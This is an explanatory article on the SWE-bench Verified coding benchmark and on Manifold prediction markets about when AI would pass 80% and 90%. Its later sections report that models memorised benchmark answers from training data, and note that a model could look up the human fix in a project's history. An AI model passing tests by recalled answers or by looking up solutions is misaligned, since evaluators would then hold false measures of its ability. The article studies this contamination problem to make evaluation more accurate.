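# Manifold markets on when AI would pass 80% and 90% on SWE-bench Verified

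## What does SWE-bench Verified measure, and how does a Manifold market on it work?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI systems repair existing software. SWE stands for software engineering. The benchmark has 500 tasks, most of them real bug reports, from 12 open-source projects written in Python. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it in August 2024 with the academics who had built the larger original, SWE-bench. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. Its users have bet on how high SWE-bench Verified scores would go and when AI would pass marks such as 80% or 90%.

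To bet sensibly on such a question, a trader needs to know how a system earns a point and whose score counts, since one model can get several quite different scores on the same 500 tasks.

### One task from start to finish

The tasks in SWE-bench come from GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their code. Users report bugs there by filing an "issue". A programmer who fixes the bug submits a "pull request", which contains the changed code and often new tests to show that the change works. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these fixes into a benchmark. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which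 left 2,294 tasks.

One task later included in SWE-bench Verified concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. According to the issue, the function `kernS` crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The AI system receives the text of this issue and a copy of SymPy from before the repair, but not the human programmer's solution or the tests used for grading. It must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add.

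Much of the work is finding which lines to change. Jimenez and colleagues found that in the original benchmark, the average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the human fix changes about 33 lines.

A program applies each patch and runs two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. For `kernS`, the new test checks that the function now returns the right expression for the input in the bug report. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the human fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The score, called the resolve rate, is the percentage of tasks resolved. Code quality doesn't affect the score because nobody reviews the patches.

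In early tests by Jimenez and colleagues, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks. It had to write each patch from files that a search program had selected, and it couldn't run any code.

### Why OpenAI cut the set to 500

Unfair tests caused some of those failures. Programmers had written the tests to check their own fixes, and had no reason to make them fair to someone who had only the issue text. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that one function accepted a setting named `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. A reasonable programmer might respond by making the setting work. The maintainers instead decided to phase it out, and the hidden test checked for a warning about this in the exact words they had agreed on while discussing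 the pull request. An AI system never sees that discussion, so it would have to guess the wording.

To remove tasks like this one, OpenAI had 93 software developers who knew Python review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original 2,294. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting some other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample. It acknowledged that a filter this strict probably removed some good tasks. From the roughly 540 tasks left, it kept as many of the hard ones as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

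The screening was imperfect, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* later reported both faulty tests and models that had trained on the solutions. Still, it roughly doubled the score of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% (166 tasks) on the new one. Part of the increase came from the new benchmark having a larger share of easy tasks. But OpenAI also found that scores rose among tasks of the same difficulty, which would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

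The developers also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer. They put 196 tasks at under 15 minutes, 259 at 15 minutes to an hour, and 45 at more than an hour, including three at more than four hours. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the human fix changed five lines on average in the quickest group and 14 in the middle one. The estimates may well be too low. When METR, another research group, had engineers attempt four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are too few to settle the matter. Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. A high score therefore shows that a system can make small, clearly described repairs in well-known Python projects, which is useful but covers much less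 than software engineering as a whole.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each is worth 0.2 percentage points. To go from 80% to 90%, a system has to solve 450 tasks instead of 400, which halves its failures from 100 to 50. It can do this without getting better at the hardest problems, since a system that solved every task rated at an hour or less, and none of the other 45, would score 91%.

The conversion holds only for developers who ran the full set, and some did not. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists GPT-5 as having been tested on 477 tasks, so solving 382 would be enough for 80%.

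### How one model gets several scores

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To open a file or run a test, it needs other software, called a scaffold or harness. Anthropic says the scaffold writes the model's prompts, turns its output into actions, and feeds the result of each action into the next prompt. The model and scaffold together make up an "agent", and the benchmark grades the agent.

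An updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 49% using a simple Anthropic scaffold that consisted of a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. In a typical run, the model looked through the project's folders, wrote a short script that reproduced the bug, changed the source code, ran the script again and submitted its patch after 12 steps. Other tasks took more than 100 steps. The model could not see the hidden tests, so it often submitted a patch as finished that then failed them.

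A model's score can change a lot depending on the scaffold. Brand and Denain cite GPT-4o, which scored 23% with SWE-Agent and 33.2% with Agentless. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 57.6% for its model R1-0528 using Agentless, but the same model scored 33% with Epoch AI's own tools, a difference of 123 tasks. The SWE-bench team responded to this problem with a "bash-only" leaderboard, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that provides only a command line. The team's full leaderboard accepts all kinds of systems.

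The other big source of variation is the number of tries. Under pass@1, a system submits one final answer per task for grading. Under pass@k, it submits k answers, and the task counts as solved if any of them passes the hidden tests. This raises the score of a system that solves tasks only some of the time. A system with a chance p of solving a task on one try has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in k independent tries. If p is 20%, the chance with ten tries is 89%.

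Between the two lies parallel sampling with selection. The system again writes several patches, but it has to choose one to submit without seeing the hidden tests. Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For every task they had the model produce ten patches, each with a test script of its own. Their system kept the three patches that passed the most of these home-made tests; the model then wrote and ran further tests to tell the three apart, and picked a winner. The whole run cost about $2,300. Because they also graded all ten patches, their results show what each way of counting does to the same work by the same model:

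| How ten patches per task become one score | Score | Tasks solved out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one at random | 45.8% | 229 |
| Let the system choose one, without the hidden tests | 57.4% | 287 |
| Count the task if any of the ten passes (pass@10) | 69.8% | 349 |

The first two rows both count as pass@1 because only one answer per task goes to the grader, although the second row took ten times as many attempts. Brand and Denain prefer to track the "single-trace" score, which comes from one attempt per task, because it is closest to what a programmer gets from a coding tool in daily use.

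Ehrlich and colleagues also pooled their patches with those of the four best systems on the leaderboard. The pool held at least one correct patch for 80.8% of the tasks, but their system scored 66.2% when it had to choose one patch for each task. Whether this result passes an 80% threshold therefore depends on whether a task counts as solved when any patch in the pool is correct or only when the chosen one is.

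### How Manifold turns this into a bet

According to Wikipedia's article *Manifold (prediction market)*, Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded the site in December 2021. Its currency is mana (Ṁ), which users can't convert into cash. Manifold gives every new user Ṁ1,000 and sells more. It relies on users' enjoyment of being right to encourage careful betting.

Traders buy shares in an outcome. A share pays Ṁ1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the outcome has a 60% chance will pay Ṁ0.50 for a share, expecting to gain Ṁ0.10 on average, and each purchase raises the price slightly. Once the price matches what traders believe, they no longer expect to profit from trading, which is why a price of Ṁ0.75 is read as a 75% probability.

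How well that works depends on how many people trade and how much mana is in the market. An automated trader takes the other side of a bet when no user will, and if its reserve is small, one modest bet can move the price a lot. Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?*, a question by the user firstuserhere about the original 2,294-task benchmark, priced each threshold separately. A copy of the page from April 2025, when the market had 26 traders, shows a 93% chance of reaching 80% and a 95% chance of reaching 90%. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, because any system that reaches 90% has also reached 80%. The gap was only two points, and evidently no trader thought correcting it was worth the mana.

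The person who writes a Manifold question also decides its outcome, or "resolves" it, using the criteria in the description and their own judgment. Moderators can step in, but Manifold's guidance restricts them mostly to abandoned markets and blatant errors. The creator's reading of the criteria stands if it can be defended, "even if poorly". Traders are therefore betting on the benchmark and, to some extent, on how the creator interprets the criteria.

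Questions about SWE-bench Verified come in three forms, the simplest of which is yes or no. One example is JaundicedBaboon's Manifold market *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?*, which had 17 traders and stood at 52% in a copy dated 19 April 2026.

A bracket market divides the possible results into ranges and prices each one, and the prices add up to about 100%. Manifold created one such market, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025*. A copy from 29 October 2025 shows prices of 59% for a best score between 75% and 85%, 31% for 85% to 90%, and 5% for anything higher. Adding the last two gives a 36% chance of at least 85%. The prices don't give the chance of reaching 80%, because 80% falls inside the 75% to 85% bracket.

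In a date market, the score is fixed and traders bet on when AI will reach it. AlanTuring's Manifold market on SWE-bench Verified, *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*, offers the years from 2025 to 2032 as answers. In a copy of the page from 9 May 2026, traders had put 82% on 2026. If no system scores 95% or higher before 2033, the market resolves "Not Applicable", which on Manifold cancels it and returns the traders' mana.

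From September 2024 to March 2025, some markets also had a "sweepstakes" version on the same page. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, residents of most US states could win real money in these versions, and Manifold's staff decided the outcome instead of the market's creator. The bracket market's sweepstakes version had 15 traders, and Manifold paid it out at partial percentages on 12 February 2025 as it closed the scheme. Manifold told its investors that it was closing the scheme chiefly because fewer people had used it than the company had hoped.

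## When did models pass 80% and 90%, and what did those scores mean?

Developers usually quote their own score from one attempt per task. By that measure, AI first passed 80% on 24 November 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, and 90% on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Other ways of counting put the 80% date as early as May 2025 or as late as April 2026. A score above 90% is harder to interpret, because many of the benchmark's tests are faulty and developers have trained their models on some of the answers.

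### The scores from 2024 to 2026

In this table, "one attempt" means one try at each task per run. Developers often average several runs.

| Date | Model and developer | Score | Scaffold and attempts | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, OpenAI | 33.2% | Agentless | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated), Anthropic | 49% | Simple Anthropic scaffold, one attempt | Anthropic |
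| December 2024 | o3 (preview), OpenAI | about 71% | OpenAI's own | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic | 72.7% | Two tools, one attempt | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic | 80.2% | Several attempts, one chosen | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, OpenAI | 74.9% of 477 tasks | OpenAI's own | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | 77.2% | Two tools, one attempt | Anthropic |
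| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | 82.0% | Several attempts, one chosen | Anthropic |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic | 80.9% | Anthropic's own, one attempt | Anthropic |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | 93.9% | Anthropic's own, one attempt | Anthropic |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | 87.6% | Anthropic's own | Anthropic |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | 97.0% | mini-SWE-agent | Vals AI |

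Scores rose fastest in the first few months. In December 2024 the best entry on the public leaderboard scored about 62%, and OpenAI announced about 71% for o3, which it had not yet released. When the Claude 4 models came out in May 2025, ForgeCode listed o3 at 69.1% and another OpenAI model, codex-1, at 72.1%. By those figures, Claude Sonnet 4 beat codex-1 by about three tasks to take the record.

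GPT-5's record in August was just as narrow. Its 74.9% beat the 74.5% of Claude Opus 4.1, but Anthropic had run all 500 tasks and OpenAI only 477. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23 tasks.

### How Anthropic got 80.9%

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports scores of 80.9% without "extended thinking" and 80.6% with it. Each score is the average of five runs. With extended thinking, the model writes out its reasoning at length before it responds, here using up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model could take in 200,000 tokens at once, and Anthropic left its effort setting, which controls how much text it produces for a problem, at the default of "high".

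Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* confirms that the headline result used no thinking budget, unlike most of the other tests in the announcement. The notes on this result don't describe the scaffold. Two months earlier, Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a command line and a file editor, and it probably used much the same tools for Opus 4.5.

An average of 80.9% is 404.5 tasks, 4.5 more than the 400 needed for 80%. If each of the 2,500 attempts had an independent 80.9% chance of success, the average would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, nearly as large as the 0.9-point margin. The real error is smaller, because a model solves most tasks either nearly always or almost never. The runs with extended thinking also scored above 80%, so the result probably wasn't luck.

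The next-highest score in Anthropic's comparison was 77.9%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, the standard GPT-5.1 76.3%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 76.2%.

Opus 4.5 scored lower when other people tested it. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the top ten models on the SWE-bench team's bash-only leaderboard, which uses the same prompt for every model. None reached 80%. Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, solving about 20 fewer tasks than in Anthropic's own runs. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 75.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%.

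Most of the difference seems to come from the setup, since Sonnet 4.5's score dropped by a similar amount, from 77.2% in Anthropic's runs to 72.8% on the leaderboard. Anthropic had added a line to Sonnet 4.5's prompt telling it to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests before attempting the problem. Using the same prompt for every model makes the comparison fairer, but, as Willison points out, it doesn't measure how much a better prompt or scaffold can raise a model's score.

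### Earlier and later dates for 80%

Anthropic had reported a score above 80% six months before Opus 4.5. According to *Introducing Claude 4*, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% with one attempt per task and 80.2% with parallel sampling, in which the model wrote several patches for each task. Anthropic discarded patches that broke the tests already visible in the project, then used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest. Anthropic didn't say how many patches the model wrote per task, so it is unknown how much more computation the extra 7.5 points required.

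A score of 80.2% means 401 tasks solved, one more than the 80% threshold requires. Claude Opus 4, tested in the same way, scored 79.4%, three tasks short. Ehrlich and colleagues had reached 80.8% earlier by pooling patches, without choosing a single answer for each task.

The press did not always separate single-attempt scores from those that used parallel sampling. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 (Fortune, 2025), it reported 77.2% for one attempt and 82.0% with parallel sampling. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, claims it's the world's best coding model* gave only the 82% score. R&D World had been more careful with Opus 4.1, calling its score of nearly 75% the highest "in standard configuration" and mentioning Sonnet 4's 80.2% separately. In October 2025, a news reader could have believed either that AI had passed 80% or that it was still almost three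 points short.

In tests by outside organizations, AI passed 80% later than November. Vals AI, which runs models in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold from the bash-only leaderboard, measured 76.4% for Opus 4.5 and 78.2% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI measured 79% for Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April 2026, scored 82.0% at Vals AI and 83% at Epoch AI. By this stricter standard, AI passed 80% almost a year after Sonnet 4's score with parallel sampling.

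Outside tests also vary in how they are run. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, which raised scores considerably. Epoch also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems.

### The jump past 90%

The record hardly moved for more than four months after Opus 4.5. Comparisons from April 2026 put Opus 4.6, released in February, at 80.8%. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a timeline of scores published by Anthropic, has it at 81.42%. The first figure is just below the record, and the second is about half a point above it.

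Mythos Preview then raised the record by more than 12 points, to 93.9%. Anthropic published the score, an average of five runs at maximum effort, in the model's system card on 7 April 2026. The one-attempt record passed both 85% and 90% that day. Anthropic gave only a limited group access to the model because of its hacking ability, so few outsiders could check the result.

Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was available to everyone. Noqta reported its score as 87.6%, below Mythos Preview but almost seven points above Opus 4.6. Anthropic's figure was about five points higher than those of the two outside testers, similar to the gap for Opus 4.5.

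Later tests outside Anthropic also produced scores above 90%. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI had measured 92% or more for ten models from six developers. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. The cheapest of the ten, GLM 5.3 Flash, cost two cents per task. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

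### Why a score above 84% is suspicious

OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark before any of these scores appeared. On 23 February 2026, it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of the tasks that models often failed. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

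It had run o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 of 500 tasks (27.6%) that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task, from the Python code checker Pylint, is to improve diagrams of a program's structure. The hidden tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests start.

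Another 26 tasks had tests that checked for things the issue did not ask for. For instance, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The audit found no serious fault in the other 418, so a system could score up to 83.6% without passing any of the 82. Opus 4.5 could have reached its 80.9% this way. Opus 4.7's 87.6% requires passing at least 20 of the faulty tasks, Mythos Preview's 93.9% at least 51, and Opus 5's 97.0% at least 67. The true numbers may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 418 tasks and some of those may be faulty too.

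A model can pass a faulty test without cheating. OpenAI described these tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and some are clearly just difficult. A model might guess the name `get_annotation`, or fix related bugs that nobody asked it to fix. A better model would presumably do this more often, but a model that had seen the answer in training would also pass.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

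The tasks come from public code that developers use to train their models. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2, and its patch included the setting. This information came from training, but possibly from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark.

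OpenAI then tested how much three models could reproduce from memory. It gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests for each task, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. Another model rated how much each reply revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had leaked the answer to the model it was questioning.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact condition that one Django fix added. Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the human fix for a task, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI published these as examples and did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. The examples show that contamination exists, but they don't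 measure how much it raised the scores.

OpenAI stopped publishing its SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in which it had found less contamination. OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic was ahead on it. But OpenAI had also helped create SWE-bench Verified, and its evidence counted against its own models too.

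Anthropic kept publishing scores and tried to measure the problem. For Opus 4.5, it removed training documents that closely matched a benchmark, including any that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with it. The company admitted that the filters were imperfect and had let through rephrased questions from a mathematics competition. In one case, the model gave the right answer even though its working led to a different one.

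Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's patches as well as its training data. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then excluded suspicious tasks, using both stricter and looser cut-offs. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the system card, Mythos Preview kept a large lead over the other models at every cut-off. Anthropic also removed all tasks with signs of memorization when comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, and reported that Opus 4.7 kept its lead.

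This is good evidence that the newer models were better than the older ones, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview could fix 93.9% of such bugs if it had not been trained on them. A search for copied text might also miss a case like `edit_only`, where the model had information about later versions of the software but wrote its own code.

A model can also cheat more directly by looking up the human fix if its copy of the project includes later history. Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks internet access during its tests.

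Faulty tests may well explain many of the remaining failures by today's best models. If difficulty were the main obstacle, these models would mostly fail the longest tasks. But in the results from Vals AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved every task rated at more than an hour and failed about 5% of those rated at 15 minutes to an hour. By comparison, Opus 4.5 had solved only 40% of the tasks rated at one to four hours.

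### Why estimates of the error rate differ

In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, well below the 16% that follows from OpenAI's audit. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best leaderboard entries had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. Applying this rate to all 85 tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved, at the same rate, gave 10%. They said a less strict reading would bring the figure closer to 5%.

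OpenAI's figure is higher mainly because its reviewers found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined. If they had found faults in 35%, the total would have been 48 tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark, which matches the top of Brand and Denain's range. OpenAI's estimate is probably closer to the truth, because at least six engineers reviewed each task and they could study many failed attempts by strong models, which made it easier to notice correct solutions that the tests rejected.

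Both estimates concern tests that reject good work. In March 2026, METR published a study of tests that accept work a project would turn down. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The newest of the five models that produced the patches was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study does not cover any model that scored above 80% with one attempt.

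Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI approval rates by 68%. A 34% approval rate, for example, would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the approval rates were on average 24.2 points below the test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the bug.

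METR did not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. The models had one try, without the comments and chance to revise that a human programmer usually gets. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they would normally run.

In a smaller check, METR had the maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one task. This looks hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of its audited tasks were faulty. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%, but chance still can't explain the difference.

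OpenAI and METR asked different questions about different tasks. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether particular failed patches were good enough to accept. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. Maintainers also know their project's conventions and may expect a fix to cover cases that the issue doesn't mention, but OpenAI's reviewers would have counted a test that required those cases as faulty.

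## How did the markets' rules treat scaffolds and self-reported scores?

Manifold seems never to have had a yes-or-no or date question about reaching 80% or 90% on SWE-bench Verified. The closest match is on Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts without betting on them. Users there have been estimating the date of the first 90% score since September 2024, in *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024). Manifold's questions covered the original SWE-bench, nearby thresholds or ranges of scores, and their creators set quite different rules for which scores to accept.

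### What "assistance" meant in the older questions

Manifold user firstuserhere's questions cover the original 2,294 SWE-bench tasks. Traders can bet on both 80% and 90% in the question about AI working "without any assistance". The matching question, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, includes 80% but goes no higher than 85%.

"Assistance" meant that testers told the model exactly which files to edit. A trader quoted this explanation from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. When firstuserhere wrote the questions, the record was 4.80% with this help and 1.96% without it. A system that finds the files itself is unassisted, however elaborate its scaffold, so the scores that developers publish today count toward the unassisted question.

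Neither question has a rule about repeated attempts or partial test sets. Traders soon disagreed over Cognition's report that Devin, unassisted, had resolved 13.86% of the tasks in a random quarter of the benchmark. firstuserhere called this misleading because the sample contained only pull requests. Other traders replied that every SWE-bench task comes from a pull request, and that GPT-4's leaderboard score also came from a random quarter. firstuserhere conceded that they might be right. Later, when traders wanted the lower answers in the assisted question paid out, a moderator offered to do it if someone sent evidence.

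### The rules side by side

Six other questions are about SWE-bench Verified itself. Manifold's own bracket question and *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, by the user SG, are both about the best score of 2025. AlanTuring's is about the year of the first 95% score, and JaundicedBaboon's is about whether Claude Sonnet 5 will exceed 85%. CampbellHutcheson's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* is about which developer would lead at the end of that year.

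The sixth is Manifold's market on when a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model will be available to the general public. A model qualifies if it matches Mythos Preview on at least three of five coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the score to match is 93.9%.

| Question | Threshold | Accepted source | Scaffolds | Repeated attempts | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, best performance in 2025 | Six ranges from 53% to 100% | AI Digest | Allowed | Pass@k barred; cap on compute | Scores may be adjusted or disqualified |
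| SG, top score in 2025 | Four ranges | Developers' announcements | "Standard" methodology | No ensembles of different approaches | No rule |
| AlanTuring, year of 95% | 95% or higher | Paper, leaderboard or "another credible source" | No rule | No rule; unlimited compute | No rule |
| CampbellHutcheson, best lab | None; highest score wins | Labs' press releases | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| JaundicedBaboon, Sonnet 5 | Above 85% | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
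| Manifold, Mythos-level model | 93.9%, plus marks on four other benchmarks | Official leaderboards only | No rule | No rule | No rule |

### Manifold's own question

Manifold took its question from a forecasting survey by the publisher AI Digest, and the score AI Digest reports decides the outcome. Manifold's rules let a system use any tools and scaffold that don't give it an unfair advantage over a human programmer, such as having several answers graded when a human gets only one, or using the internet when a human can't.

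The ban on pass@k follows from the first example. A programmer fixing a real bug doesn't have the hidden tests, so they can't keep trying answers until one passes. This reasoning doesn't apply to parallel sampling with selection, because there the system also chooses its answer without the hidden tests.

The limit on spending might cover it. The compute for a task must cost no more than the wages of a human who could do it equally well. Ten attempts can easily stay within that limit. The run by Ehrlich and colleagues cost about $4.60 a task, which an engineer on $60 an hour earns in under five minutes. A single attempt by an expensive model might exceed it. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard run by Princeton's HAL project, one run of Claude Opus 4.1 over 50 tasks cost about $1,600, or $32 a task. The same engineer earns that in about half an hour, and many of the benchmark's tasks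 should take less than 15 minutes. HAL's figure doesn't account for discounts on text that a model has already processed, so the real bill was probably lower.

The contamination rule would be harder to apply. A score can be adjusted or thrown out if there is evidence that contamination substantially raised it, but Manifold gives no method for calculating the adjustment. OpenAI published its evidence in February 2026, after the question's deadline, and did not say how many points to deduct.

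In practice, AI Digest settled its survey on 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. That is exactly Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.5, so AI Digest accepted a self-reported score and deducted nothing for contamination. It also did not use the 82.0% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored with parallel sampling. This choice did not affect Manifold's traders, because both scores fall between 75% and 85%, but it would have decided the market if the threshold had been 81% or 82%.

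AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly counted 74.5% as the best score by mid-2025, although Anthropic had announced 80.2% with parallel sampling in May.

### Rules with undefined terms

SG accepts official announcements from companies, research labs and academic institutions that develop AI. The score must be "verifiable", and the developer must have used the "standard SWE-Bench Verified methodology". It is hard to say what that methodology is, because the SWE-bench team's full leaderboard includes both simple single-loop agents and systems that make several attempts and review them. SG also excludes ensembles of different approaches. Several attempts by one model probably don't count as different approaches, though Anthropic's method used a separate scoring model to choose among them.

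SG's ranges have a gap as well. One ends at 84% and the next starts at 85%, so a system that solved 422 tasks, or 84.4%, would fall into neither. Manifold's own question avoids this because a score on a boundary goes into the higher range.

Traders didn't always stick to the source SG named. One called it very safe to bet against a top score below 70%, because Claude Opus 4 had 73.2% on the official leaderboard, which SG's rules don't mention. The argument was still sound, since Anthropic had announced 72.5% for the same model.

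AlanTuring's Manifold question requires the 95% score to appear in a peer-reviewed paper on arXiv, a site that mostly hosts papers before peer review, or as an official leaderboard entry. But its examples of leaderboards end with "another credible source", which could allow almost anything, including a developer's announcement. The question also allows unlimited compute, the opposite of Manifold's rule.

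HAL, one of the sources AlanTuring named, fits the question badly. Its current leaderboard uses 50 of the 500 tasks, so each is worth two percentage points and a system would need to solve 48, or 96%, to reach the threshold. The best score is 72%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-Agent, and the same model scored 40% in a different scaffold. HAL had also tested models on all 500 tasks, but its older SWE-bench page lists only three models, the best at 38%.

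CampbellHutcheson's rule is the simplest. The lab with the highest score in an official press release wins, and labs may use any scaffold.

Some Manifold users wrote more precise rules for other benchmarks. *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*, about the original SWE-bench, depends on the first result that OpenAI publishes, so later improvements don't count. A rule like this wouldn't have settled which Claude Sonnet 4 score to use, because Anthropic published its 72.7% and 80.2% on the same day. *Will a frontier model score above 90% on the APEX-SWE benchmark* requires a pass@1 score before 2028 from the official leaderboard or a peer-reviewed publication, but a pass@1 score can still involve parallel sampling.

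### Three results at an 80% threshold

Suppose each creator had asked about 80% and kept the other rules. The three results below are Sonnet 4's score with parallel sampling, Opus 4.5's score in Anthropic's own runs, and Opus 4.5's score on the bash-only leaderboard. Suppose also that JaundicedBaboon's question had named the model in each column.

| Whose rules | 80.2%, parallel sampling | 80.9%, one attempt, self-reported | 76.8%, bash-only leaderboard |
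|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Open: not pass@k, but the cost is unknown | Passes | Irrelevant, because a higher score counts |
| SG | Open: may not be "standard" | Passes if an announcement makes a score "verifiable" | Irrelevant, because a higher score counts |
| AlanTuring | Open: depends on who is "credible" | Open for the same reason | Counts, but falls short |
| CampbellHutcheson | Passes | Passes | Not a press release |
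| JaundicedBaboon | Open | Open, though it probably passes | Open: may or may not outweigh the 80.9% |
| Manifold, Mythos-level model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts, but falls short |

AI passed 80% in May 2025 according to CampbellHutcheson's source, but under the leaderboard rule in the last row, Opus 4.5 had still not done so in February 2026. The 80.2% result is the hardest to classify, because four of the six creators left open whether it counted. AI Digest's treatment of the later 82.0% result suggests that 80.2% would not have counted for Manifold's own question.

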